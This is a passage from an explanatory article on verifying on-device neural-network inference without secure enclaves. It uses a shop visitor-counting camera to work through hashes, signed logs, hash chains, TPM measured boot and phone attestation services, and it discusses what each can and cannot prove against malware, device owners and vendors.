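# Verifying that a neural network ran unmodified on a device without a secure enclave

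## What has to be shown, and why is it hard without an enclave?

On-device inference means running a trained neural network on the machine that gathers the data, such as a phone, camera or wearable sensor, instead of sending the data to a server. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, explains that developers choose it because it gives faster answers, reduces network traffic and lets personal data stay on the device. But it also makes the result harder to rely on from a distance, because someone who receives a number from a remote camera has only that number and cannot inspect the camera as a company can inspect its own servers.

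Verifying on-device inference means showing that the intended network ran, that nobody altered its answer, and that the input stayed private. The most direct way to show this is with a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of a processor that runs code the main operating system can neither read nor change. Many devices have no enclave, or none that can hold a neural network, so the evidence has to come from another source.

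### One picture's path through a shop camera

Suppose a camera above a shop door counts visitors with a small image classifier, a neural network that labels each picture "somebody entering", "somebody leaving" or "nobody". The vendor promises that only an hourly count leaves the camera, never the pictures. The landlord sets part of the rent by visitor numbers, and an auditor has to confirm that the count is correct and that the vendor keeps its promise.

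The sensor converts light into a grid of raw pixel values. Preprocessing code crops the grid to the doorway, shrinks it to the size the classifier expects and rescales the brightness. The classifier is a file in the camera's permanent storage. At startup the inference software, the program that runs neural networks, reads this file and copies the weights (the numbers that training produced) into working memory. For each picture, it passes the weights and the shrunken image to the main processor or to an NPU, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks, and gets back three scores. The highest score decides the class. When the class is "somebody entering", a counter goes up by one, and at the end of the hour the camera sends the total to a server.

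An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, and several of the easiest attacks don't change the model. They could crop the image slightly tighter, which cuts off the edge of the doorway and lowers the count, or patch the counter to drop every tenth visitor even though the model classified each one correctly. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that even on well-protected hardware, a correctly working accelerator cannot stop someone from tampering with the preprocessing before it or the results after it.

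### Five claims

"The model ran unmodified and privately" sounds like one statement. For the camera it breaks into five:

1. The right model was present. The file in storage is the classifier that the vendor and the auditor agreed on.
2. That model was executed. The processor used those weights, with the right code, from start to finish, on this picture.
3. The input came from the sensor, and not from a stored picture of an empty doorway.
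4. The reported output is the one computed. Nobody changed the class, the counter or the hourly total afterwards.
5. The input was not disclosed. The picture did not leave the camera, whole or in part.

The second claim implies the first, but a device can store the unmodified model while its processor runs another one. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for verifiable inference on microcontrollers, gives a similar list of requirements. The verifier must be able to reject results that software forged without running the network, results from a different device or model, and results from an incomplete run or other code. The input must come from the physical interface, and the verifier must be able to check all this without receiving the raw input.

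That last requirement is narrower than the fifth claim, because a proof can hide the picture from the auditor while the camera sends the same picture to somebody else. Unlike the first four claims, which concern a single run, the fifth covers everything the camera ever transmits, so evidence about one run cannot settle it.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. If one weight in the classifier changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code or data that a device takes so that someone can later compare it with a known-good value. An auditor who holds the known-good hash of the classifier can recognise the file by its hash.

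A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The camera keeps the private key, and the auditor holds the matching public key. The camera uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and the auditor uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. A valid signature shows that the message came from a holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the message is true, because the camera can sign "412 visitors" even when 600 came in.

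Attestation combines the two tools. It is signed evidence about a device's state that a remote party uses to judge whether to trust the device. The device that produces the evidence is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the prover the "attester" and adds a "relying party", who acts on the verifier's verdict. In the shop, the camera is the prover, the auditor is the verifier and the landlord is the relying party.

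A dishonest camera could resend last week's evidence, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the prover has to include in the message it signs. A matching nonce shows that the message was signed after the nonce was created, but not when the other values in the message were generated. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have generated them long before, for instance at startup. A camera that started on Monday with the right model can sign Monday's measurement with a new nonce on Friday, even if its memory has changed in between.

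The camera has to take the measurement and protect the key. If its operating system does both, an altered operating system can report the hash of the unaltered one, which is why Birkholz and colleagues want the measuring part isolated from the part it measures. A lower component can measure the operating system, but then the auditor needs a reason to trust that component, and the same problem recurs at each level below. The chain ends at the root of trust, the component that the auditor has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. In a good design, this is a small piece of code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. Birkholz and colleagues also mention simple single-use devices, such as a Bluetooth speaker, where the only real isolation may be the "sturdy housing".

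### Malware, the owner and the vendor

How far we can trust a piece of evidence depends on who might want to fake it. Three adversaries matter for the camera, and they have very different powers.

Malware that controls the operating system can read and write all ordinary memory, replace files, intercept pictures and request signatures in the camera's name. It usually arrives over the network and leaves the hardware unchanged.

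An owner with physical access can do more. The shopkeeper, who would pay less rent if fewer people came in, can unscrew the housing, read the storage chip, connect a circuit in place of the sensor, or disturb the supply voltage to cause a processor error that helps them. Oesch and colleagues separate this kind of device capture from laboratory access, where an attacker opens the chip package and probes the circuit inside. Many designs defend against much less. Kiri and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker may copy the contents of the storage chip, but they exclude fault injection and invasive changes to the hardware. Much more easily, the shopkeeper can tape a photograph of an empty doorway in front of the lens, which no hash or signature made inside the camera would reveal.

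The adversary here is the vendor, which writes the software, chooses the model, often installs the keys and publishes the known-good hashes. In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore published evidence that eufy home cameras were uploading thumbnail images and facial recognition data to the company's cloud servers even with cloud storage switched off, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review*. New York's attorney general investigated and later announced a $450,000 settlement with three companies that distributed the cameras. The investigation also found that anyone with the right link could watch some live video feeds without logging in, according to the National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement Over eufy Home Security Camera* (2025). Because eufy's own software sent the uploads, comparing it with known-good hashes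 supplied by eufy would not have detected them.

The same evidence can therefore expose one attack and miss another. Suppose that fixed startup code measures the operating system and the model file each time the camera starts, and that a separate chip signs the result together with the auditor's nonce. If malware has replaced the model file, the hash no longer matches and the auditor finds out after the next restart. If the shopkeeper feeds recorded pictures into the sensor's connector, no file has changed and the hashes still match. They also match if the vendor ships an update that uploads thumbnails, because the vendor publishes the hash of that update too. An auditor who inspects the source code and computes the known-good hashes independently can check the vendor, but still cannot detect the photograph on the lens.

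Published defences need careful reading for this reason, because some of them trust the vendor. Kiri and colleagues assume an honest model provider, since a provider who can choose any model gains nothing by forging results. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not help a customer who suspects the vendor of collecting pictures. Oesch and colleagues also assume a trustworthy release process in their main scenario and treat a backdoor in an official release as a separate case. Across the field, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defence papers address attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Much of this work protects the vendor's model from the person holding the device, whereas an auditor of the shop camera often needs protection from the vendor.

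### What an enclave would supply, and why it is often missing

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines an enclave as an area where unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code that runs there. If the classifier and inference software ran inside an enclave, malware elsewhere on the camera could not swap the weights or alter the scores, and the enclave could sign the class before releasing it. This would cover the first, second and fourth claims against malware. It would do little against a dishonest vendor, who supplies the code that runs inside, and the consortium places sophisticated physical attacks outside the technology's scope. Oesch and colleagues describe two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that broke the enclaves of Arm and Intel processors by abusing the chips' own power-management controls.

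The cheapest devices have too little secure memory to hold a neural network. Kiri and colleagues put the secure memory of low-end microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes, while even compact neural networks need orders of magnitude more.

Phones have more memory, but the placement of their accelerator, the NPU, is a second obstacle. Most phones use Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for a few sensitive programs. Manufacturers fix the division when the device starts. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that they usually give the secure world a limited amount of memory and some security-related devices. They leave the NPU in the normal world because ordinary apps need it for tasks such as object detection and photo editing. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a language model with eight billion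 parameters. The weights alone take about 8 GB, on phones that have 24 GB at most. With only the main processor available, the model took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments), a step that the NPU on their test board speeds up 12.5 times. The shop camera's visitor-counting classifier is far smaller, so the memory figure does not apply to it, but it would still run outside the protected area if it used the NPU. Oesch and colleagues conclude that attestation that measures only the main processor gives no information about the accelerator attached to it.

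Enclaves can run vision models, but with some loss of speed or accuracy. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used an Nvidia board for edge devices whose enclave has a small reserved memory and no access to the graphics processor. An unmodified image classifier of about 83 MB took 4.43 seconds per inference inside the enclave, compared with 1.02 seconds on the graphics processor. Compressing the model to about 3.5 MB and rewriting the arithmetic to handle four numbers at a time cut the enclave time to 1.08 seconds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easy test with ten classes, fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. On the harder ImageNet test, the accuracy of a slightly larger compressed version fell further, from 79.7% to 76.4%.

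This result leaves an auditor with two complications. The compressed network has a different hash from the original, so "the right model" has to mean the compressed one. The ordinary operating system also still delivers the picture to the enclave through shared memory, so malware could replace it before it arrives. Even running the whole model inside an enclave doesn't establish the third claim unless the enclave also controls the sensor.

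Many devices without a usable enclave have a security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and hashes and produces signatures. People easily confuse these chips with enclaves. The Confidential Computing Consortium credits a typical TPM with protecting "keys only", and notes that it cannot run arbitrary programs or guarantee that the data presented to it is correct. Birkholz and colleagues, writing about attestation, likewise note that a TPM collects no values itself and relies on another component to supply them. Such a chip stops a thief from copying a camera's private key, but malware on the camera can still give it a false statement to sign. A device with such a chip therefore still doesn't run the model in an enclave, and neither does a phone whose enclave guards the signing key while the network runs on an NPU outside it.

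### Signing at the edges or covering the whole path

The easiest evidence to produce without an enclave comes from boundary measurement and signing, in which the device hashes the model file, the input and the output where they enter or leave the inference software, then signs the hashes. Alpay and Alpay (2026) built such a record on a Pixel 10 phone and state in *AccretionLink* that it is neither remote attestation nor proof that the model or its outputs are correct. End-to-end attestation must cover the whole path from captured input through execution to output, and it must be rooted in something that the checked software cannot alter.

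The difference shows when malware attacks the camera. Let M be the agreed classifier, x a picture of a woman walking in, and n the auditor's nonce. Write H for the hash function. An honest camera runs M on x, gets the output y = "somebody entering", and signs the record

(n, H(M), H(x), H(y)).

Now malware leaves the file M in storage and loads another classifier, M′, into working memory. M′ overlooks one visitor in ten, and this woman is one of them, so its output is y′ = "nobody". The malware hashes the untouched file and has the camera's key sign

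(n, H(M), H(x), H(y′)).

This second record passes all of the auditor's checks, even though the woman goes uncounted. The signature is valid, the nonce is the right one, H(M) equals the known-good value, and H(y′) matches the reported output. The auditor could expose the fraud by running M on x, but that requires the picture, which the vendor has promised to keep on the camera. The record shows only that software with access to the camera's key put these four values together after the auditor sent n.

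With end-to-end attestation, a component out of the malware's reach would read the picture from the sensor, measure the code and weights in the memory they run from, keep all other software away until the run ends, and then sign the output. Evidence that a particular program ran to completion and produced a particular output is called proof of execution. If the malware loads M′, the measurement is H(M′) and the auditor rejects it. If it interrupts the run, the component signs nothing. If it changes "somebody entering" to "nobody" afterwards, the signature no longer verifies. If the camera runs the network on an NPU, the component would also have to control the NPU and its memory, or the malware could make the same swap there.

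## What does a signed record of the model, input and output prove?

Each signed record covers one picture. The shop camera makes thousands of records a month, and the auditor may collect them only once in that time, so someone has time to alter or remove a few. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also depends on the record before it, with a signature on the latest hash. Alpay and Alpay built such a chain into AccretionLink, their audit app for a Pixel 10 phone. The construction below simplifies theirs.

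### Building the chain

For each record the device takes four hashes: of the model file, the input, the output and the execution log. The execution log is a report that the inference software writes about the run, for instance which processor did the work and whether any part of the network fell back to another one. Together with an index and the time, these hashes make up the record Rᵢ. The device then computes

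rᵢ = H(Rᵢ, rᵢ₋₁),

starting from r₀, which is 32 zero bytes. Since r₁ goes into r₂, and r₂ into r₃, the latest value depends on every bit of every record so far. At a checkpoint the device signs three things: the number of records n, the time, and rₙ. That one signature covers the whole history.

Alpay and Alpay's encoding puts the length of each variable-length field in front of it. Without the lengths, "1" followed by "23" would give the same bytes as "12" followed by "3", and two different records would share a hash. The encoding also gives records and checkpoints different fixed labels, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

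### Three hours of visitor counts

For simplicity, suppose the camera writes one record per hour, and the output is that hour's visitor total. The output is 31 in R₁, 48 in R₂ and 40 in R₃. The camera signs one checkpoint at eleven o'clock, covering R₁ and R₂, and another at noon, covering all three. Someone who wants a lower rent would like to change the 48 in R₂ to 38. In every case below, the auditor knows the camera's public key.

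| Tampering | Auditor kept no earlier checkpoint | Auditor kept the noon checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Change 48 to 38 in R₂ | Caught: r₂ no longer matches the value stored with R₃ | Caught |
| Change R₂ and recompute r₂ and r₃ | Caught: r₃ differs from the signed value | Caught |
| Delete R₂ | Caught: the index jumps from 1 to 3 | Caught |
| Delete R₃ | Caught: the checkpoint gives three records and the file holds two | Caught |
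| Delete R₃ and hand over the eleven o'clock checkpoint | Missed | Caught |
| Change R₂, recompute, and sign again with the camera's key | Missed | Caught |
| Write 38 into R₂ in the first place | Missed | Missed |

Ma and Tsudik named the deletion of the newest entries a truncation attack, according to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents. The auditor can use the signed count to detect simple deletion, but not a rollback, in which the attacker also restores the older checkpoint, because that checkpoint is still valid. To detect a rollback, the auditor needs a value from outside the camera. If they kept the noon checkpoint, they can require at least three records and check that the first three still lead to r₃. If they kept only the eleven o'clock checkpoint, they can detect changes to R₂, but an attacker can still drop or rewrite R₃ undetected.

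A dishonest camera can also maintain two histories, each of which passes every check, and show one to the auditor and the other to the landlord. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), auditors therefore collect checkpoints from several parties and require proof that the checkpoints are consistent with a single history. The design also replaces the chain with a tree of hashes, which keeps proofs small even for a camera that records every picture. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a chain, but took 3 KB with their tree.

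### AccretionLink on a Pixel 10

AccretionLink describes a privacy attack on public posts. Someone who chooses which of a person's genuine posts a profiling program sees can help it guess that person's income, education, relationship status or age without editing the posts. Alpay and Alpay found that such selection improved the guesses slightly at every length they tested. In 6 of 109 cases, a selector guided by the model turned a right answer into a confident wrong one. The app runs this audit on the phone so users don't have to send draft posts to a server.

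The neural network, a version of EmbeddingGemma with 300 million parameters, turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. The phone's NPU encoded each of the 1,622 posts from 52 synthetic profiles exactly once, at a median of 51 milliseconds per post. The inference software reported that no part of the network fell back to the main processor.

The signed chain covers much less than this. Its checkpoint authenticates three records of operations in the app, but not the 1,622 encodings. In the main record, the input hash is of a file of attack results computed earlier. The model hash is of the model file, which the app hashes again just before it adds the record. The execution hash is of a report from an NPU run, and the output hash ties the other three to the app's check of the results file. Alpay and Alpay state that this does not mean the NPU run produced those results, though a reader who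 sees a model hash next to an output hash could easily assume that it does.

Alpay and Alpay's verifier checks that the log's indices are consecutive, recomputes every link and compares the result with the signed value. It also uses a public key that the auditor fixed before receiving the log. Otherwise, an attacker could invent a log, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. The app's built-in checker has this weakness because it accepts whatever key comes with the file, so they supply a separate program that checks the log against the fixed key.

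With the key fixed, tampering with the log after signing is provably infeasible. Suppose the auditor accepts a log that differs from the one the phone signed. If the phone never signed the log's checkpoint, somebody has forged a signature. If it did, two different logs end in the same hash, rₙ. Where their chains first meet, two different inputs must have produced the same hash, which SHA-256 makes infeasible. Detecting a rollback also requires an earlier checkpoint stored off the phone. The app has no tamper-proof counter or outside log, so anyone who restores its old files and state together can remove records that it never exported.

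Alpay and Alpay do not claim remote attestation, and their threat model excludes a compromised operating system. They also qualify the evidence that the signing key was in StrongBox, a separate security chip. Android reported that it was, and the exported file includes a label to that effect, but the signature doesn't cover the label, so anybody can edit it. The report also came from the phone itself, and an app can rely on this local check only if the operating system is trustworthy (Android Developers Blog, 2017). A remote auditor would need a certificate from the hardware, which AccretionLink does not export.

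### Why a protected key doesn't protect the record

Even if the key really is in a security chip, malware could still run M′ and sign the hash of M. According to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*, an attacker who compromises the operating system can't extract such a key but might still use any app's keys on the device.

The swap works with any record format, because every field reaches the chip from software. Malware with the same access can submit anything that legitimate software could. It can copy the known-good model hash from an old record, without keeping the model file, and add an invented accelerator report with plausible timings. No check of the log can then distinguish it from the log of an uncompromised camera. Another field helps only if malware cannot compute its correct value without running M.

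Signing does not catch honest mistakes either. If the software hashes the model file in storage while last week's version is still in working memory, the log names the new model although the old one produced the output. A faulty accelerator can also produce a wrong output, which the device then signs. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), which describes a prototype that logs policy decisions about AI requests, states that a signature does not prove that inference ran correctly. Beshane had removed a dummy proof circuit left over from the system's previous version. The released code did not reproduce the performance figures published for that version.

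A log can, however, protect records that predate the attack. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) does this with a key that changes after every entry. In this scheme, the camera and the auditor share a secret A₁. The camera uses A₁ to authenticate the first record, computes A₂ = H(A₁), and erases A₁. Malware that arrives at record 500 can read A₅₀₀ but cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so it cannot forge record 499 or anything before it. With one permanent key, as in AccretionLink, the same malware could rewrite and re-sign everything since the last checkpoint that somebody else holds. The auditor knows A₁ and could forge records too, so the landlord has to trust the auditor.

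No such scheme protects records written after the takeover because, as Schneier and Kelsey observe, the attacker then controls what the machine logs. Newer systems have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which logs the actions of AI programs that use tools, explicitly adopts Schneier and Kelsey's threat boundary. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a verifier for records of AI agents communicating with each other, claims to detect only changes made after signing, and assumes that the capturing software and the signer are honest.

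### Which of the five claims survive

The conclusions an auditor can draw therefore depend on when the attacker took control. A record is "early" if correctly working software wrote it and the auditor received a checkpoint covering it before the takeover. The table shows which claims the signed log supports.

| Claim | Malware | Owner with physical access | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right model was present | Early records only | Early records only | No |
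| That model was executed | Early records only | Early records only | No |
| The input came from the sensor | Early records only | No | No |
| The reported output is the one computed | Early records only | Early records only | No |
| The input was not disclosed | No | No | No |

The vendor wrote the recording software and controlled it from the start, so it has no early records. The owner can defeat the sensor claim by taping a photograph over the lens, without taking over any software.

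The log doesn't prove the disclosure claim in any of these cases, because it contains only what the software recorded and would omit a secret upload. AccretionLink's app does not request internet permission, which is useful evidence about the app, but the operating system enforces that permission, so the auditor has to trust the operating system. The picture's hash can also let an outsider confirm a guess about the picture, unless the device mixes a random value into the hash.

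A guarantee that covers only records made before malware took over the device is weaker than it looks, because the log doesn't show when the takeover happened. The malware can keep adding to the chain of records without a break. An auditor who finds malware in June cannot tell from the log whether May's records were made before the takeover.

### Letting another party sign

Customers of online AI services have a related problem, because they can't see which model answered them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and appear in 187 research papers. The audit found that 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's identity.

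AEX adds a signed field to the service's ordinary response. The customer sends a request, ideally with a nonce, and the provider signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the complete answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, the provider builds a hash chain that starts from the request's hash and adds each piece with its number, so a middleman cannot drop or reorder pieces or cut the answer short unnoticed. A middleman with a legitimate reason to rewrite the request signs a receipt that links the version it received to the version it passed on.

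Guan says AEX's signed link between request and output does not show which weights ran or whether the provider added a hidden prompt, but defends it as "narrower but more realistic" than a proof of model identity. Stronger methods need special hardware or evidence from inside the model, while AEX needs one extra field and works with services that keep their models secret. In Guan's prototype, which used a simulator instead of a real model, checking a simple response took a median of half a millisecond.

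The argument is convincing for resellers. The official provider has no reason to help a reseller cheat, so its signature is good evidence against a reseller that does. The argument is much less convincing when the provider is the suspect, and Guan concedes that a malicious signer's attestation proves only that this party signed. In the shop, the auditor doubts the vendor, whose software produces the signature. A link of this type would still protect the hourly totals on their way to the landlord, because a server relaying them could not change 48 to 38 without invalidating the camera's signature.

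*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI systems while they run, found no vendor selling certificates that bind each output to its input and to the model's weights.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol for AI agents, which are programs that act for an owner by calling other services. Agents or their operators normally write the logs of what the agents did, so a compromised agent or a dishonest operator can falsify them. In Sello, the service that receives the call instead signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains hashes of what the agent sent and what it got back, along with the type of action, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log that allows additions but no silent deletions. A complete receipt takes 467 bytes, and creating one took about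 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop.

This removes the conflict of interest, as long as at least one of the services is honest. But an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, and a service can collude with the agent's operator. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera writes that adoption is zero in 2026 because services gain nothing from issuing receipts.

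The landlord's server could sign a receipt for the camera's report of "48 visitors, ten to eleven", and neither side could later dispute the number sent. But the classification happens entirely inside the camera, so there is no other party to sign a receipt for it. Receipts would not expose secret uploads either, because the server collecting the pictures would probably belong to the vendor, which would not issue any.

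### The case for keeping such records

Signed records are still worth having, mainly because they commit the vendor to an account of what happened before it knows what the auditor will check. Suppose somebody stands at the door from ten to eleven on a random Tuesday and counts 48 visitors. If the auditor already holds a checkpoint for a record that gives 38, the vendor cannot correct it. Without that early commitment, the vendor could wait for the auditor's counts and adjust its own to match. If the auditor picks hours at random and counts accurately enough to notice false records, a vendor that falsifies one hour in ten has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of going undetected through twenty such visits.

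The commitment does not have to reveal anything else. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme for smart devices in which the device sends a trusted party one hash per log, and that party's storage does not grow with the number of entries. The full log can stay on the device until there is a dispute.

An outside copy also exposes later tampering by the people who run the system. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe their company's signed ledger for AI agents and admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite past records and sign them again. The chain doesn't prevent this, but anyone with an earlier export can prove it happened. They also warn that a set of valid records may be incomplete, as once happened with their own export function. A fixed schedule makes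 missing records easier to detect. If the camera must send the auditor 24 records a day, a missing hour is obvious, although a visitor left out of an hourly total is not.

Signatures also help to assign responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for investigating failures among AI agents, attributes every validly signed message to the holder of the key, including messages from a dishonest insider. If an investigator later recovers M′ from the camera's memory, the signed hash of M is evidence that the camera misreported which model it ran, and the vendor cannot easily claim that it never promised a particular model. But malware could also have used the key, so the signature alone does not show who falsified the record.

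Producing a signed record takes little time. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, Beshane measured a median of 142 microseconds to make a decision and write and sign its record, compared with about one microsecond for the decision alone. At that speed, the record may still be in working memory when the program continues, and a power cut would erase it. A shopkeeper could cause this deliberately by unplugging the device. Waiting until storage confirmed the write raised the median to 16 milliseconds. That delay is short enough for a camera that writes one record an hour, even with a processor a hundred times slower.

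## How far can a measured startup vouch for the model?

AccretionLink's log fails against malware because software chooses every field that the security chip signs. A trusted platform module (TPM) has registers that software can change but cannot set to a value of its choice. In measured boot, each program in the startup sequence hashes the next one and passes the hash to the TPM before starting it, so the TPM records the hash of any altered program before that program can run.

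### Adding measurements to a register

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the procedure for routers and switches, and it works the same way in a camera. A TPM contains between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each large enough for one hash. Software can only submit a measurement m, and the TPM then updates the register by the rule

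PCR_new = H(PCR_old, m).

Suppose that startup code fixed in the shop camera's processor measures the firmware, which measures the operating system, which measures the inference software, which measures the model file. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 hexadecimal digits, so the table below uses a toy hash function that multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the new measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0. Changing one byte of the inference software changes its measurement from 138 to 671, and changing one byte of the model file changes its measurement from 926 to 350.

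| Component | Measurement | PCR, nothing changed | PCR, inference software changed | PCR, model file changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 705 | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Inference software | 138 (changed: 671) | 925 | 458 | 925 |
| Model file | 926 (changed: 350) | 601 | 124 | 25 |

The auditor expects 601, so either change is visible. The altered inference software could submit 926, the correct measurement, and load a different model. The register would still end at 124, because the operating system measured that software before starting it. To hide the change, the attacker would need to submit another measurement that returns the register to 601. Submitting 757 does this with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement with SHA-256.

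The auditor has to trust the fixed startup code, the root of trust. Fedorkow and colleagues also require that nobody can reset the registers without running that code again. If the shopkeeper could reset the TPM alone while altered software kept running, that software could submit 412, 705, 138 and 926 to get 601. Fedorkow and colleagues also recommend physically protecting the TPM, because a thief could move it from a genuine device into a counterfeit, which might then pass as genuine.

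### What the auditor receives

The auditor requests evidence by sending a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the selected PCR values, and the result is called a quote. The key it signs with, the attestation key, can sign only quotes, so malware can't write "PCR = 601" into its own message and have the TPM sign it.

The auditor also needs to know that the key belongs to this camera. In the scheme Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the manufacturer installs a certificate that ties the attestation key to the device's serial number. Without that certificate, a compromised camera could forward the nonce to an unmodified camera and return that camera's quote as its own.

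Along with the quote, the camera sends an event log that lists every measurement. The log needs no signature, because the auditor can recompute the PCR from it and compare the result with the quote. The auditor then compares each entry with a reference value, the known-good hash of an approved version. An ordinary computer starts programs in a varying order, which changes the final PCR value, so the auditor has to go through the log. A camera that always starts the same four components in the same order has one correct final PCR value.

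Measured boot differs from secure boot, which refuses to start software without a valid signature. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, points out that measurements can also expose malicious drivers that carry a valid signature. If the vendor signs an update that uploads thumbnails, the update still changes the PCR, so the auditor at least learns that the software changed. But every honest update changes the PCR too, and somebody has to supply new reference values. Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to do this in most cases, though they leave the choice to whoever runs the verifier. An auditor who suspects the vendor should compute the values from inspected code.

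The model appears in the quote only if some program measures it. Measured boot can stop once the operating system is running, although Linux has a component that keeps measuring programs as they start. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that approved software can still load a poisoned model, and that a trusted model can run on a compromised platform. The auditor therefore needs evidence about both the model and the platform.

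### What phones can attest

Suppose the vendor instead sells the visitor counter as an app for an old phone mounted above the door. Phone apps usually can't request a TPM quote, but Android and Apple offer their own attestation services.

With Android key attestation, the app asks the phone to create a key pair and passes on a random challenge from the auditor. The secure hardware issues a certificate for the new key. According to Android's *Key and ID attestation*, the certificate shows whether the key is kept in ordinary software, an enclave or StrongBox, and what the key may do. It also gives the operating system version and shows whether the phone started with verified software. It names the app and includes its version number and a hash of the developer's signing certificate.

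The auditor checks that the certificates form a chain to Google's root key. This is impossible with AccretionLink, which exports no such chain. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that a valid chain shows that the key has the properties listed in the certificate and is in hardware that Google believes to be secure. The auditor must check the chain away from the phone and consult Google's list of revoked keys. Some older phones produce similar certificates in software, signed with a key that anyone can read in Android's source code. Google usually revokes a leaked hardware key within days of discovering the leak, but until then an attacker can use it to forge certificates.

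Unlike a TPM quote with its log, this certificate doesn't list the measured programs, and it describes the phone only as it was when the key was created. A key created in January can still sign records in June, though the phone may have changed since. The auditor can limit this by asking for a new key each month. The app's name comes from the operating system, so it is reliable only if that system is intact. An update that uploads thumbnails would have the same developer certificate and a new version number.

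*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) uses such keys to sign receipts when an AI program on a phone reads licensed articles. The paper acknowledges that key attestation does not prove the app is unmodified, and leaves combining it with Google's Play Integrity service to future work.

Play Integrity gives the app developer's server a verdict from Google. Android's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* tells developers to check that Google Play recognises the app's signing certificate, and to compare a hash or nonce in the verdict with the original request. The verdict also covers the phone. According to Android, phones running Android 13 or later have needed hardware-backed evidence of a verified startup to pass this part since May 2025.

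With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips. According to A-SIT Plus, Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app can sign later messages with the key, and a counter that must increase helps the server recognise replayed messages. Apple presents the service as a defence against modified apps that send false data, such as invented quiz results or game cheats.

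| Evidence | About the key | About the app | About the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | Held in a TPM, if the certificate is valid | Hashes of its files, if the system measured them | Hashes of the components measured since startup |
| Android key attestation | Where it is and what it may do | Name, version and developer certificate, according to the operating system | Startup state and version when the key was created |
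| Play Integrity | Nothing about the app's own keys | Whether Google Play recognises it | Google's verdict on the device |
| App Attest | Created in the Secure Enclave | Whether it is a genuine copy | Genuine Apple hardware |

None of this evidence shows which computation the app performed. When the app reports "412 visitors", it generates the message and supplies the hash that the service binds or signs. App Attest can show that a genuine copy of the app sent the number. To conclude that the classifier produced it, the auditor must also know from the code that the app always runs the classifier, and must assume that nothing interfered while it ran. If the app downloads its model after installation, a correct signature on the app does not verify the model.

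### Dependence on Apple and Google

These services also give two companies a say in which devices an auditor can accept. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects several complaints about this. A contributor to the discussion of the EU's age-verification app urged its developers to drop Play Integrity and App Attest, arguing that they would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. GrapheneOS, which makes an alternative version of Android, argues that such services will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition". Tsai also quotes a developer who welcomes App Attest's arrival on the Mac because it will help protect their app's servers.

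The objection is strongest against Play Integrity and App Attest, where Google or Apple judges the app or the device. Android key attestation leaves more of the judgement to the auditor. Its certificate shows whether the phone started with the manufacturer's software or with software verified by a key the owner installed, and it includes a hash of that key. An auditor could therefore accept GrapheneOS, although the certificate chain still normally ends at Google.

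A camera with a TPM needs neither company. Fedorkow and colleagues also allow the device's owner to install new keys in the TPM, for instance after inspecting the device in a secure location. In the shop, the auditor should install them instead, because the camera's owner may be the shopkeeper.

### Certificates for single answers

A measured startup describes the system, while an auditor wants evidence about a particular answer. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose to combine the two in "inference provenance certificates". For each answer, their software would assemble a record with seven fields:

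- the time, in milliseconds
- a hash of the query
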